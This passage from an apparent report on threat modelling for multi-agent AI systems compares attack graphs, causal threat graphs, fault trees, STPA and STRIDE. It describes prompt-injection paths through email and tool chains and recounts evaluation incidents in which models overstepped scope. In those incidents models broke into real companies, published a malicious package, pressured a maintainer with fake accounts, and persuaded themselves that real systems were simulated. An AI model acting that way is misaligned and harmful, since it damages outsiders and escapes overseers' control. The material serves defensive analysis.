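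The same weakness, "context ignoring", appears in the rules for the orchestrator, the fetcher and the categorizer. If exploiting it works 80% of the time for each agent, independently, and everything else always works, the attack has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. ATAG's calculation gives 0.8⁷, or about 21%, because it counts some steps more than once when later rules combine conclusions that share them.

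Even 51% may be too low, because all the agents use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and text that works on one may well work on the others. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that independence fails for agents because tool outputs and the state of the environment depend on each other.

In the email graph, the path-listing algorithm would find four chains from the first injection to the final leak. The rules require the steps in all four, so blocking any one chain stops the attack, even though the chains look like alternatives when listed. The printed algorithm also doesn't check whether a path has returned to a step it already contains. Neither test application has such a loop, but the wholesaler's shared memory would create one, and the algorithm would extend the path forever.

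ATAG separately scores each agent by multiplying its number of connections, used as a stand-in for impact, by the success rate of attacks on its model. An agent with many harmless connections could therefore score higher than the one that can send mail.

### How well ATAG was tested

Gandhi and colleagues attacked their two test applications and report that the graphs captured every attack. They don't report how often the attacks succeeded or give risk scores for the applications. They wrote the rules for these particular scenarios, so the match shows that the notation can express the attacks, but it isn't evidence that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of.

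The email graph doesn't fully match its attack either. It begins with prompt injection at the orchestrator, which receives the user's request, but the hostile text arrives in a mail that the fetcher retrieves. According to the graph, sanitising the orchestrator's input would stop the whole attack, but this would work only if the orchestrator also sanitised the retrieved mail. The facts include no attacker, so the model doesn't distinguish someone who can write the user's request from someone who can only send mail. MulVAL would allow a condition that makes this distinction.

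### The causal threat graph and its metrics

Dehghantanha and Homayoun do distinguish such attackers in their five classes of adversary, and they draw a simpler "causal threat graph". Its nodes are stages of the agent's work or states of the system, and its arrows show how one compromise leads to the next. Each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and any precondition, and the analyst can mark where a defence would interrupt the attack. A person draws the graph for a given scenario without using a rule engine.

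The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path returns to its start. The wholesaler could still include the false note by drawing the intake agent twice, once for Monday and once for Tuesday, which also shows that the attack lasts overnight.

Three of the proposed metrics help to measure how far an attacker gets:

- **Unsafe action rate** is the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that violates policy.
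- **Privilege-escalation distance** is the number of arrows on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action.
- **Time-to-contain** is the time from the start of an incident until an automatic switch or a person stops it.

In the wholesaler's three-agent system, the shortest path to a leaked discount list runs from the supplier page through the research and reply agents, a distance of 3. If the research agent stops reading supplier pages, the attacker has to start with an email to the intake agent, and the distance rises to 4. A greater distance is supposed to mean more barriers. But every arrow adds the same amount, so the wholesaler could also raise the distance without improving security by adding an agent that forwards messages unchanged.

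Dehghantanha and Homayoun report no measurements of their own. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) cite them in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* and measure the unsafe action rate in a system where a validator reviews each task before an executor carries it out. To simulate poisoned memory, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Every unsafe task went through without further checks, but none did with an authorisation layer outside the model, even though the validator was still compromised in every trial.

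This result is useful because it separates two arrows that a single success rate would merge. The attacker reached the validator every time but got no further. In a second experiment on the authorisation layer, signed approvals gave no protection against an attacker who had the signing key, and all the protection came from the separate list of permitted actions. Because the team forged the approvals itself, the figures show what happens after a compromise, not how likely one is.

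The 100% and 0% rates cover only the 24 unsafe tasks out of 60. Under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition, which counts all scenarios, the undefended rate would be 24/60 = 40%. *AURA-Eval* (2026) uses another definition and reports rates from 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52% for an open-weight model, so rates with the same name may not be comparable. Nobody seems to have published measurements of privilege-escalation distance or time-to-contain for agents.

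### Growth

Some attack graphs have a node for every possible state of the whole system, so 20 yes-or-no conditions can produce 2²⁰ nodes, more than a million. MulVAL avoids this by giving each condition its own node, and *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) notes that MulVAL's running time grows only polynomially.

The number of paths can still become unmanageable. If 20 agents are arranged in five stages of four, and every agent sends messages to all four in the next stage, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 routes through them, and ATAG lists every one. Its largest test application had five agents, and the paper leaves larger systems to future work.

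*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a program that reads the source code of servers that offer tools to agents and uses a language model to judge whether the output or effect of one tool could feed another. A server with 22 tools has 22 × 21 = 462 ordered pairs to check. To keep the search manageable, SCAN-MCP considers chains of at most four tools, so it misses longer ones.

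SCAN-MCP produced 8,422 reports of dangerous chains from 10,121 servers. The team checked 20 chain reports from a sample of 100 servers by running the chains in an isolated environment, and 19 worked. The last tool did not achieve the same effect by itself in any of the 19. In one case, a tool that ran commands blocked dangerous ones, but another tool could write them to a file that the first would then run. The sample contained no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of all chain reports. SCAN-MCP also doesn't follow chains from one server to another, though many agents would make such chains possible.

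### Keeping the description current

An attack graph can miss attacks if the facts it is built from are incomplete. The printed facts for ATAG's email application omit which model the categorizer uses. This is probably a slip, since the text says that all the agents use the same model. But the rules for the categorizer need the missing fact, so anyone who ran the printed list would get a graph without the data theft.

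Software can extract some of these facts from code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this for 5,399 projects, recovering the agents, tools, memory and approval rules and the connections between them. A typical graph had about 200 nodes and took 14 seconds to build, so a developer could rebuild it after every change. The researchers checked 100 of the reported risks by hand and found that 73 were real. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risks, and found 9 risks that had been missed.

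AgentFlow works on Python programs that use one of five common frameworks, and excludes finished products such as OpenClaw. For those programs, it could supply much of what ATAG's users now have to write by hand, but not the rules. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* describes adapting MulVAL's facts and rules to a new field as substantial engineering work, and tries using AI to draft the rules, though for testing websites rather than agents.

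Companies that already map attack paths through corporate accounts have begun to add agents to their maps. Microsoft (2026) shows its Defender product mapping a path from an API exposed to the internet to an agent with sensitive data. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) announces a similar extension covering agents' identities, credentials and workflows. Both are vendors' descriptions of their own products. Such maps can show that an agent has access to a database, but not necessarily whether a stranger's text would make the agent use that access.

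### When the model doesn't do the same thing twice

In a MulVAL graph, an attack step is either possible or impossible, whereas a model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. AgentFlow deals with this by including every connection the program permits. This suits a reviewer who wants to miss as little as possible, but it produces paths that rarely or never work.

Tests can rule out some candidate paths. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) listed the ways text from a less trusted source could reach a more trusted part of an agent's context, then tried them with real models. In one of the 12 agents, the planted text arrived on 87% of the candidate paths but changed the model's behaviour on only 53%. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) also found that attacks combining several methods did not consistently succeed more often than attacks using a single method, perhaps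 because each extra step is another chance to fail.

An investigator can also build the graph from records of what the agents did. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) links agents' messages and tool requests to the files and processes they affected, in chronological order. The investigator can then trace a leaked discount list back to the mail that caused it without assuming how the model usually behaves. The records don't include paths that no attacker has taken yet, so the wholesaler would still need a graph of possible attacks, with each arrow labelled with its success rate in repeated tests.

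## Incidents in which no one attacked the agent

Every path in the wholesaler's attack graph begins with hostile text in an email or on a supplier's page. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests, although no outsider had planted text for them. Anthropic had asked the models to complete a hacking exercise.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

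Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability before releasing them. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find secret data, the "flag". The testing company Irregular built the environments for the exercises described here. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic adds to its released models.

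Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, after searching 141,006 test runs. It added a fourth, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document told the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
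| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Broke into the real company's web application, downloaded user records and, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, deleted an account | In that run, the application stopped responding |
| An internal research model | A timer shut down the target machine after 24 hours | Searched nearby network addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system | The model stopped after coming across the company's name |
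| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model cut off its own target by mistake, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it still considered the configuration error the immediate cause, but had come to think that the error had also exposed a failure in how the models behaved. Anthropic calls the two main problems biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

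The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool outputs one at a time, the copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in its reasoning. It described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

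Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task. It also found no single cause in their training, although it now thinks that leaving certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake and probably contributed.

### A British test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. The main difference, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, is that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The agents needed it to download tools, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

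AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

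The agent went out of bounds in runs where an error in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. It also did so in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which covers the part the model's behaviour played. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replaying the task in a simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the summary also included a section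 forbidding the attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where it might work better.

Switching to another model would reduce the problem but not remove it. Six of the seven models in these experiments frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

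### What a list of attackers would have included

No outsider had a hostile goal during Anthropic's tests, and the people running the tests wanted them to be safe. A reviewer writing adversary models for the test environment in advance might have listed a thief who wanted an unreleased model, a rival who wanted to spoil the results, and a dishonest employee at Irregular. All three are worth considering, but none describes what happened.

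A week before Anthropic's July announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's case.

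The organisations that the models broke into, by contrast, faced an intruder using basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords and finding pages that required no login. An adversary model that assumed a stranger with modest skills and plenty of time would have covered this, and the usual defences would have helped. It would have been wrong only about the intruder's goal, which was to find a flag that the organisations didn't have. That mistake matters if a company has skimped on security because it thinks it has nothing worth stealing.

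Attacker-centred analysis therefore misses the event when the agent's operator does it, but not when the victims do. The operator can partly fill this gap by treating the agent itself as an adversary and limiting the harm it could do, whatever the reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the agent this way, and an agent persona would do the same.

Asset-led analysis could also have missed the danger, because the databases and accounts at risk belonged to other people and would not appear on a list of the operator's own assets. A reviewer can correct this quite easily by adding "any system the agent can reach, whoever owns it" to the list. Anthropic notes that a test environment may seem low-risk because nothing in it is real, and says it needs to change how it models such threats.

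### What a component review would have caught

A component review could have missed the network connection because Anthropic and Irregular didn't know it existed. A diagram based on their understanding would have shown a sealed test environment, and a reviewer could have checked every element without finding the fault. If the diagram had shown the data flow from the test environment to the internet, a reviewer would have asked about it because it crosses a trust boundary.

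The reviewer therefore had to test the diagram against the real system for every machine. Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found in the exercise, and the internal research model went through its target machines. Checking only the agent's own machine would have missed the last route. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths, along with live monitoring, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

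The diagram would have shown AISI's connection as intentional. Reviewers checking each component would have asked whether the risk was acceptable, and AISI had already judged that it was with earlier models. AISI admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. A reviewer can reduce the risk of an outdated judgement by recording which models it covers, so that a new model triggers another review.

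The other faults are harder to find by reviewing one component at a time. The timer worked as its designers intended, and the fictional company's name isn't a component. A reviewer using Singapore's ARC framework, which lists malfunctioning tools as a failure mode, would have had a better chance of finding the broken command for giving up.

### Microsoft's catalogue of failures

Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agents, first published in April 2025, covers both safety and security. A security failure damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the agent system, while a safety failure harms users or society. In the test incidents, the operators' systems lost nothing, so for the operators these were safety failures, but the companies whose data the models took would call them security breaches. With a single catalogue, a reviewer can record such a failure without first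 deciding which kind it is.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on a year of red teaming, in which the company's staff attacked agents already in use. It adds seven failure modes and describes nearly all of them as attacks. The last column shows whether something similar could happen by accident. It is an illustration and not part of the taxonomy.

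| New failure mode | What happens | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | An honest supplier words a description badly |
| Goal hijacking | Hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Excluded by the definition |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims permissions it doesn't have, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | An agent misstates its role by mistake |
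| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Content on a screen carries instructions that people don't notice | The agent misreads a badly designed page |
| Session context contamination | Data from early in a session biases later reasoning | The agent relies on its own early mistake |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A tool server exploits the trust that the protocol gives it, for example by overriding another server | Two honest servers give conflicting instructions |
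| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools or instructions | A curious employee asks about them |

Session context contamination is the closest match for the Mythos 5 PyPI incident. Microsoft defines it as caused by an adversary, but here the model's own early conclusion that the internet was simulated seems to have had the same effect. Microsoft suggests tracking where each piece of an agent's context came from, which might help in both cases if the tracking also separated the model's guesses from verified facts.

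The emphasis on attacks is understandable, since red teamers act as attackers. They found that injection through outside content was the most reliable way in. Their work can't show how often agents cause harm when nobody is attacking, so the lack of accidents among the new entries is not evidence that accidents are rare. Microsoft advises readers to ask whether each failure could occur in their own system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it. Those questions also apply to accidents if the reviewer ignores the word "adversary" in the definitions.

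### A tree with faults as its leaves

An attack tree has a goal at its root, but the same diagram works just as well with a harmful outcome that nobody wants. Safety engineers call this a fault tree, and they used it decades before Schneier popularised attack trees. The fault tree below is for the break-ins, reconstructed from Anthropic's accounts.

**Outcome: a model in a hacking test breaks into an outsider's system (AND)**

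- The model can reach the internet (OR)
  - Its own machine has a connection
  - Something else in the exercise has a connection that the model can use
- The model looks beyond its target (OR)
  - It has lost its target and can't give up (AND)
    - The target goes down (OR)
      - A timer shuts it down
      - The model disables it by mistake
    - No working command ends the task
  - It fails to find the flag on the target
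  - A document in the exercise points to a real public service
- The model treats the outside system as permitted (OR)
  - It takes the system for a simulation
  - It takes a real company for part of the exercise
- No person or program stops the run in time
- The outsider's defences fail

The AND and OR branches work as before, so closing every internet connection prevents the outcome whatever the model does. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened in isolated environments. AISI still needs some realism in its tests and is building finer network controls instead.

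Anthropic's replays of the incidents show how well some of the other leaves can be closed:

- **Giving up.** When the instructions gave the internal research model a clear way to end the task, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down.
- **Permission.** Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.
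- **Scope.** A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the latest item in the prompt, but in only 40% if three turns of the model's own work came after it.

A working command that lets the agent give up is easy to provide and seems to help a great deal, but it affects only one of the three reasons the agent looks beyond the target. The scope reminder would have to be repeated constantly and would still sometimes fail.

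The rules for attack costs don't apply to faults, which need probabilities instead. An analyst takes the cheapest branch of an OR node because an attacker would choose it, but nobody chooses between a timer and a mistake. More runs make a fault more likely to occur, just as persistence makes an attacker more likely to succeed. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, so a developer would probably not see a break-in during a hundred trial runs. However, the six are not independent, since four came from the same exercise, so the rate depends more on how often faulty exercises were in use than on chance in each run.

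Attacks and faults can also share a tree, and this can change which defence looks best. In the wholesaler's original tree, letting the agent send mail only to registered customers blocked the competitor's cheapest attack. Suppose we change the root to "the discount list leaves the company" and add a branch in which the model attaches the list to the wrong reply. That reply goes to a registered customer, so the address restriction doesn't help. Software that blocks any outgoing mail containing the list would stop both the mistake and the attack, provided it also recognised the list when the agent copied it into the text.

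### STPA: starting from unsafe control actions

A fault tree contains only the faults that its author thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, offers a more systematic way to look for them. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who controls what, with the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, or "control action", the analyst asks whether it could cause harm in any of four ways:

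- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is unsafe;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

The analyst then looks for reasons each unsafe action might happen. The following table applies the questions to the test incidents as an illustration, and is not a published analysis.

| Control action | How it was unsafe | Incident |
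|---|---|---|
| Testers tell the model which systems are in scope | Missing | All four of Anthropic's |
| The test software ends the task when the model gives up | Missing | Early Opus 4.6 |
| A timer shuts down the target | Too early, with the model still at work | Internal research model |
| Testers allow internet access | Too long, since it outlasted the downloading of tools | AISI |
| Testers stop the run | Too late, up to three days after the behaviour began | AISI |
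| The model sends commands to another system | Given although the owner had not agreed | All five |

None of these questions requires an attacker. People or ordinary software perform most of the control actions in the table. Examining these actions has an advantage over examining the model alone, because testers can repair a timer or a prompt more easily than retrain a model.

In STPA, a controller acts on a picture of the process it controls, and an accident often begins when that picture is wrong. Anthropic's testers thought the environment was sealed and told the model so in the prompt. Nobody was monitoring the connection, so no feedback corrected them. The fault tree records "its own machine has a connection" only as a fault, but an STPA analyst would also ask how the testers would find out about it. That question leads to a simple check, a program that tries to reach the internet from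 every machine before each run and cancels the run if it succeeds.

At this stage, the analyst can still include an attacker as another possible cause of an unsafe action. The wholesaler's agent might send the discount list to the wrong person because of a planted instruction or a mix-up, and the analyst would record both under the same action. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely either cause is, so the wholesaler would still need an adversary model for the planted instruction and some record of errors for the mix-up. The table was also written with hindsight, and a team that had asked about the timer before the test might well have concluded that 24 hours was plenty.

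## Arguments and experiments on which starting point finds more threats

Anyone who already knows how EchoLeak worked can reconstruct it with STRIDE, an attack tree or a list of assets. It is harder to tell which of these would have led a reviewer to the attack beforehand. Several people have argued for a particular starting point, and a few researchers have run experiments, though on conventional software and mostly with students.

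### Intel's case for starting from assets

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) argue for asset-led analysis of AI on the grounds that attacks multiply too quickly for reviewers to analyse them one at a time. A reviewer who works from ATLAS, for instance, picks an attack, looks for a weakness in the product that would permit each of its steps, and then goes through the product again for the next attack.

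Attackers' targets change more slowly than their methods. New ways to plant text in a prompt keep appearing, but the target is still the prompt. In Intel's method, the reviewer therefore examines the product once, records what an attacker could do to each asset, and reuses that record when a new attack appears.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort the assets into eight types. The last column applies them to the furniture wholesaler's agent.

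| Asset type | What it includes | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Requests, earlier conversation, retrieved text, tool descriptions and results | Customers' mails and the agent's notes |
| Outputs | Text, error messages and requests to tools | Replies and searches of the shared drive |
| Output details | Confidence scores and explanations | The agent's reasons for a reply |
| Datasets | Data for training, testing or retrieval | The shared drive |
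| Model parameters | The model's weights, their updates and intermediate calculations | The rented model |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules for judging the system | The rule that flags a suspicious reply |
| Validation or monitoring results | Performance reports and known errors | A list of attacks that got past the filter |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, data processing and training | The AI developer's training settings |

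For each asset, the reviewer records which of nine capabilities an attacker could gain. Four are degrees of reading, from seeing the whole asset down to noticing how often the system uses it. Four are degrees of writing, and the ninth is withholding the asset, for example by deleting it. Prompt injection depends on a kind of writing called "contribute", which means adding to an asset without being able to read it. The stranger who mails the wholesaler has this capability, because the mail is added to instructions and notes that the stranger never sees.

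The reviewer then traces how effects spread. Control over one component usually gives a weaker capability over the whole asset. For example, the stranger can write anything in the mail but can only contribute to the prompt. A capability over one asset also gives some influence over whatever depends on it, such as the outputs produced from an input or the model trained on a dataset. If one agent's output is another's input, the influence passes from the first agent to the second.

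In the wholesaler's three-agent system, the stranger's influence would spread along the same path as in the attack graph. But "influence" could mean anything from slightly changing the wording of the final reply to dictating it. An attack graph can at least include a measured success rate for each arrow.

### How the analysis engine decides

The reviewer's record of assets and capabilities is the "adversary footprint". Some entries come from weaknesses in the product, and others are assumptions about components the company obtained elsewhere. The wholesaler can't inspect how the AI developer trained the rented model, but it can write down its reasons for trusting the model, such as the developer's reputation or outside research on the model.

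A separate knowledge base lists attacks by the minimum capabilities they require. In Intel's example, an attacker wants a prohibited advert to pass an image filter. The attacker has to contribute pictures with a hidden pattern to the filter's training data, and later put the same pattern in the advert. An attacker who can't afford the advertising space can't use the weakness, even after planting it.

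Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built an engine that compares the two lists. Its rule is:

attack *a* is in scope if, for every requirement *r* of *a*, some capability *c* in the footprint satisfies *r*

A stronger capability also satisfies a weaker requirement. The rule amounts to a two-level attack tree, with the requirements under an AND node and the ways to meet each one under an OR node. It is easier to reuse than a tree drawn by hand because when a new attack appears, somebody adds its requirements to the knowledge base once, and every company with a footprint can run the comparison again.

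This makes Intel's argument about keeping up fairly convincing, but only for the work that remains after somebody has discovered an attack and expressed it as requirements. The engine can't report an attack that isn't in the knowledge base, so the knowledge base needs updating as often as any other catalogue.

The printed rule also pools the capabilities of all attackers. Suppose the wholesaler's agent read strangers' mail but sent replies only to staff. A stranger could contribute to the inputs and a dishonest warehouse worker could read the outputs. The engine would put theft of the discount list in scope, although neither person could steal it alone. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do tell reviewers to distinguish adversaries with different access. The simplest way would be to keep a separate footprint for each adversary, which requires adversary models.

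### What Intel's two examples show

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the engine but report no test of it, and they are still building the knowledge base. They illustrate the method with two worked examples. The first is a system that answers questions from a company's documents, and their analysis identifies the filter around the language model as the weak point. The second is a coding agent for Rust programming. In one attack, the agent names an internal software package without specifying the company's private registry, so the build tool downloads an attacker's package of the same name from a public registry.

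They argue that traditional analysis would concentrate on the environment where the code runs, while theirs reveals the whole path. That may be true, but nobody analysed the same agent with another method. The examples also include no figures for missed threats, false alarms or hours spent.

The coding agent also fits the scheme awkwardly. Its six key assets include the ability to run commands, the user's code and the package registry credentials, none of which clearly fits any of the eight types. The attack's requirements are worded as "write access" and the ability to start a build, rather than in terms of the nine capabilities. An engine can match the two lists only if they use the same terms, so a version for agents probably needs more asset types, especially for tools and permissions.

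Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues don't want to replace attack catalogues. They expect defenders to benefit most from using both approaches.

### Shostack's objection to imagining attackers

In a much older objection to attacker-centred analysis, Adam Shostack argues that engineers find it hard to imagine attackers systematically, because no fixed procedure leads from a list of attackers to a list of threats. The approach also invites disputes about who would attack a system. If a developer insists that nobody would attack a furniture wholesaler, a reviewer can't refute this with a diagram.

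A vivid picture of the attacker can also mislead the team. *Cyber Threat Modeling*, a 2016 blog post that Nancy Mead co-wrote for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes this criticism. The designers of a national-security system might picture a foreign state and prepare for a sophisticated attack, but overlook that the same state could get in through a much simpler entry point and escalate from there.

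The reply is that a reviewer can't judge an agent's tools without considering who can write to its context. Suppose the wholesaler has two agents with the same mail tool. One reads only instructions the owner types, and the other reads the public inbox. Only the second gives a stranger an easy way to misuse the tool, but a reviewer who rates the tool by itself would have to rate it the same for both agents.

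This seems right, but it answers only part of Shostack's objection. Whether a stranger can write to the context is a factual question that a good data flow diagram will often answer. Intel's "contribute" capability records the answer without requiring anyone to imagine a person. An attacker's motives are still open to dispute, but this matters less when an attack is easy to repeat, as with Agentjacking.

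Whether a defence works can still depend on the attacker's goal. Limiting the agent's mail to registered customers stops a competitor without an account, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the agent to send a customer a false delivery date, because that mail goes to a permitted address. Both attackers have the same access to the agent and use the same tool. The reviewer can notice that the restriction stops only one of them without agreeing with the developer about which attacker is more likely.

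### Four ways for a method to do well

These arguments don't show how people perform when they use a method. To measure that, researchers have to separate four things:

- **Coverage**, or recall, is the share of real threats that the reviewers find.
- **Precision** is the share of reported threats that are real.
- **Agreement** is the extent to which different reviewers find the same threats.
- **Time** is how long the analysis takes.

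With TP for correctly reported threats, FN for overlooked ones and FP for incorrect ones, the first two are:

coverage = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose a system has 50 real threats. One team reports 40 threats, of which 20 are real, so its coverage is 40% and its precision is 50%. Another team reports 12, all of them real, so its coverage is 24% and its precision is 100%. The first team has found more real threats, but somebody has to spend time discarding its 20 mistakes.

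Nobody has a complete list of the threats to a realistic system, so researchers measure coverage against a substitute, such as a list compiled by experts. The choice of substitute can favour one method over another.

### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

The SEI compared STRIDE, persona non grata and a third method, Security Cards, in 2015 and 2016. Security Cards is a deck of cards that a team uses to brainstorm about how an attack could harm people and about attackers' motives, resources and methods.

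*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports that more than 250 people took part, including novices, practitioners returning to study and professionals. They learned the methods at three universities, and *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) calls them student teams. Each team applied one method to one system, then learned a second method and applied it to another. The systems were a drone and an aircraft maintenance application. The researchers counted the types of threat each team found, missed or reported wrongly, and compared the results with an expert analysis.

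Mead's main comparison covers 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using persona non grata. The table combines this comparison with the findings in *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, a 2018 SEI post.

| Method | Threat types found | False positives | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Depended largely on the team's background | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | Almost all, taking the teams together | Many | Low |
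| Persona non grata | A limited subset | Few | High |

None of the three methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The study did not measure time, although Mead's 2016 post calls it onerous to apply STRIDE's checklists to every component.

The study doesn't show that either the attacker or the architecture is the better place to start. Security Cards and persona non grata both make a team think about attackers, yet their results were nearly opposite. What the team does next seems to matter at least as much as where it starts. The cards encourage people to collect unusual ideas, whereas a persona keeps them focused on what a few people might do.

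High agreement between teams makes their reviews easier to compare, but it can also mean that they all miss the same threats. If two teams each find 36% of the threats independently, together they should find 1 − 0.64² = 59%, and three teams should find about 74%. If all three find the same threats, the total stays at 36%. A company that can afford a second review may therefore find more threats by using a different method than by repeating persona non grata.

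The false positives are also uncertain, because some teams reported threats that weren't on the experts' list, and Mead notes that these may have been mistakes or "just unusual". Marking against that list will most disadvantage a method that encourages unusual ideas. The wholesaler would probably lose less by spending an hour checking a strange idea than by missing a way to steal the discount list, so Security Cards may suit it better than the number of false positives suggests.

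Mead's team tried to combine the methods' strengths in a hybrid. People brainstorm with the cards, discard attackers who have no realistic way in, and then record each remaining attacker's goal, target and actions. The team applied the hybrid to a small example and later to a medium-sized real project, but Mead could draw no general conclusions from the project. In a 2018 review of threat-modelling methods, the Software Engineering Institute called the study of the hybrid inconclusive. Mead's 2016 post asked for the original comparison to be replicated before anyone made strong claims about a single method.

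### How much 57 students found with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured STRIDE in more detail but didn't compare it with another method. The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science, from three years of the same course. They worked in small teams to analyse an online newspaper publishing system. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of threat trees to help them apply STRIDE's six categories.

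In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version without security controls. In the third year, four teams analysed one with authentication and authorisation. The figures are averages per team, with all members' hours added together.

| Measure | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the data flow diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Coverage | 36% | 31% |
| Total hours | 25.1 | 73.75 |
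| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The hourly rates exclude the time spent writing up the threats. Including it halves the earlier rate to 0.9. The fall in the third year wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only four teams.

Most of the threats the students reported were correct, but they overlooked about two thirds of the threats. Results varied widely between teams. In the first two years, the best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Two strong teams raised the average coverage above the median, which was only about 26%. Teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats.

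The students considered STRIDE easy or moderately difficult and didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that had more difficulty looking for threats tended to find more of them. Finishing a STRIDE analysis easily is therefore not evidence that the analysis is complete.

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's threat trees, and they counted applicable entries that a team left out as overlooked. A valid threat from outside the trees therefore could not raise a team's coverage and could lower its precision. This is a reasonable way to test how thoroughly students apply STRIDE, but it would be unfair for comparing STRIDE with personas. The 36% coverage figure also can't be compared with the SEI's results, which used a list made by experts.

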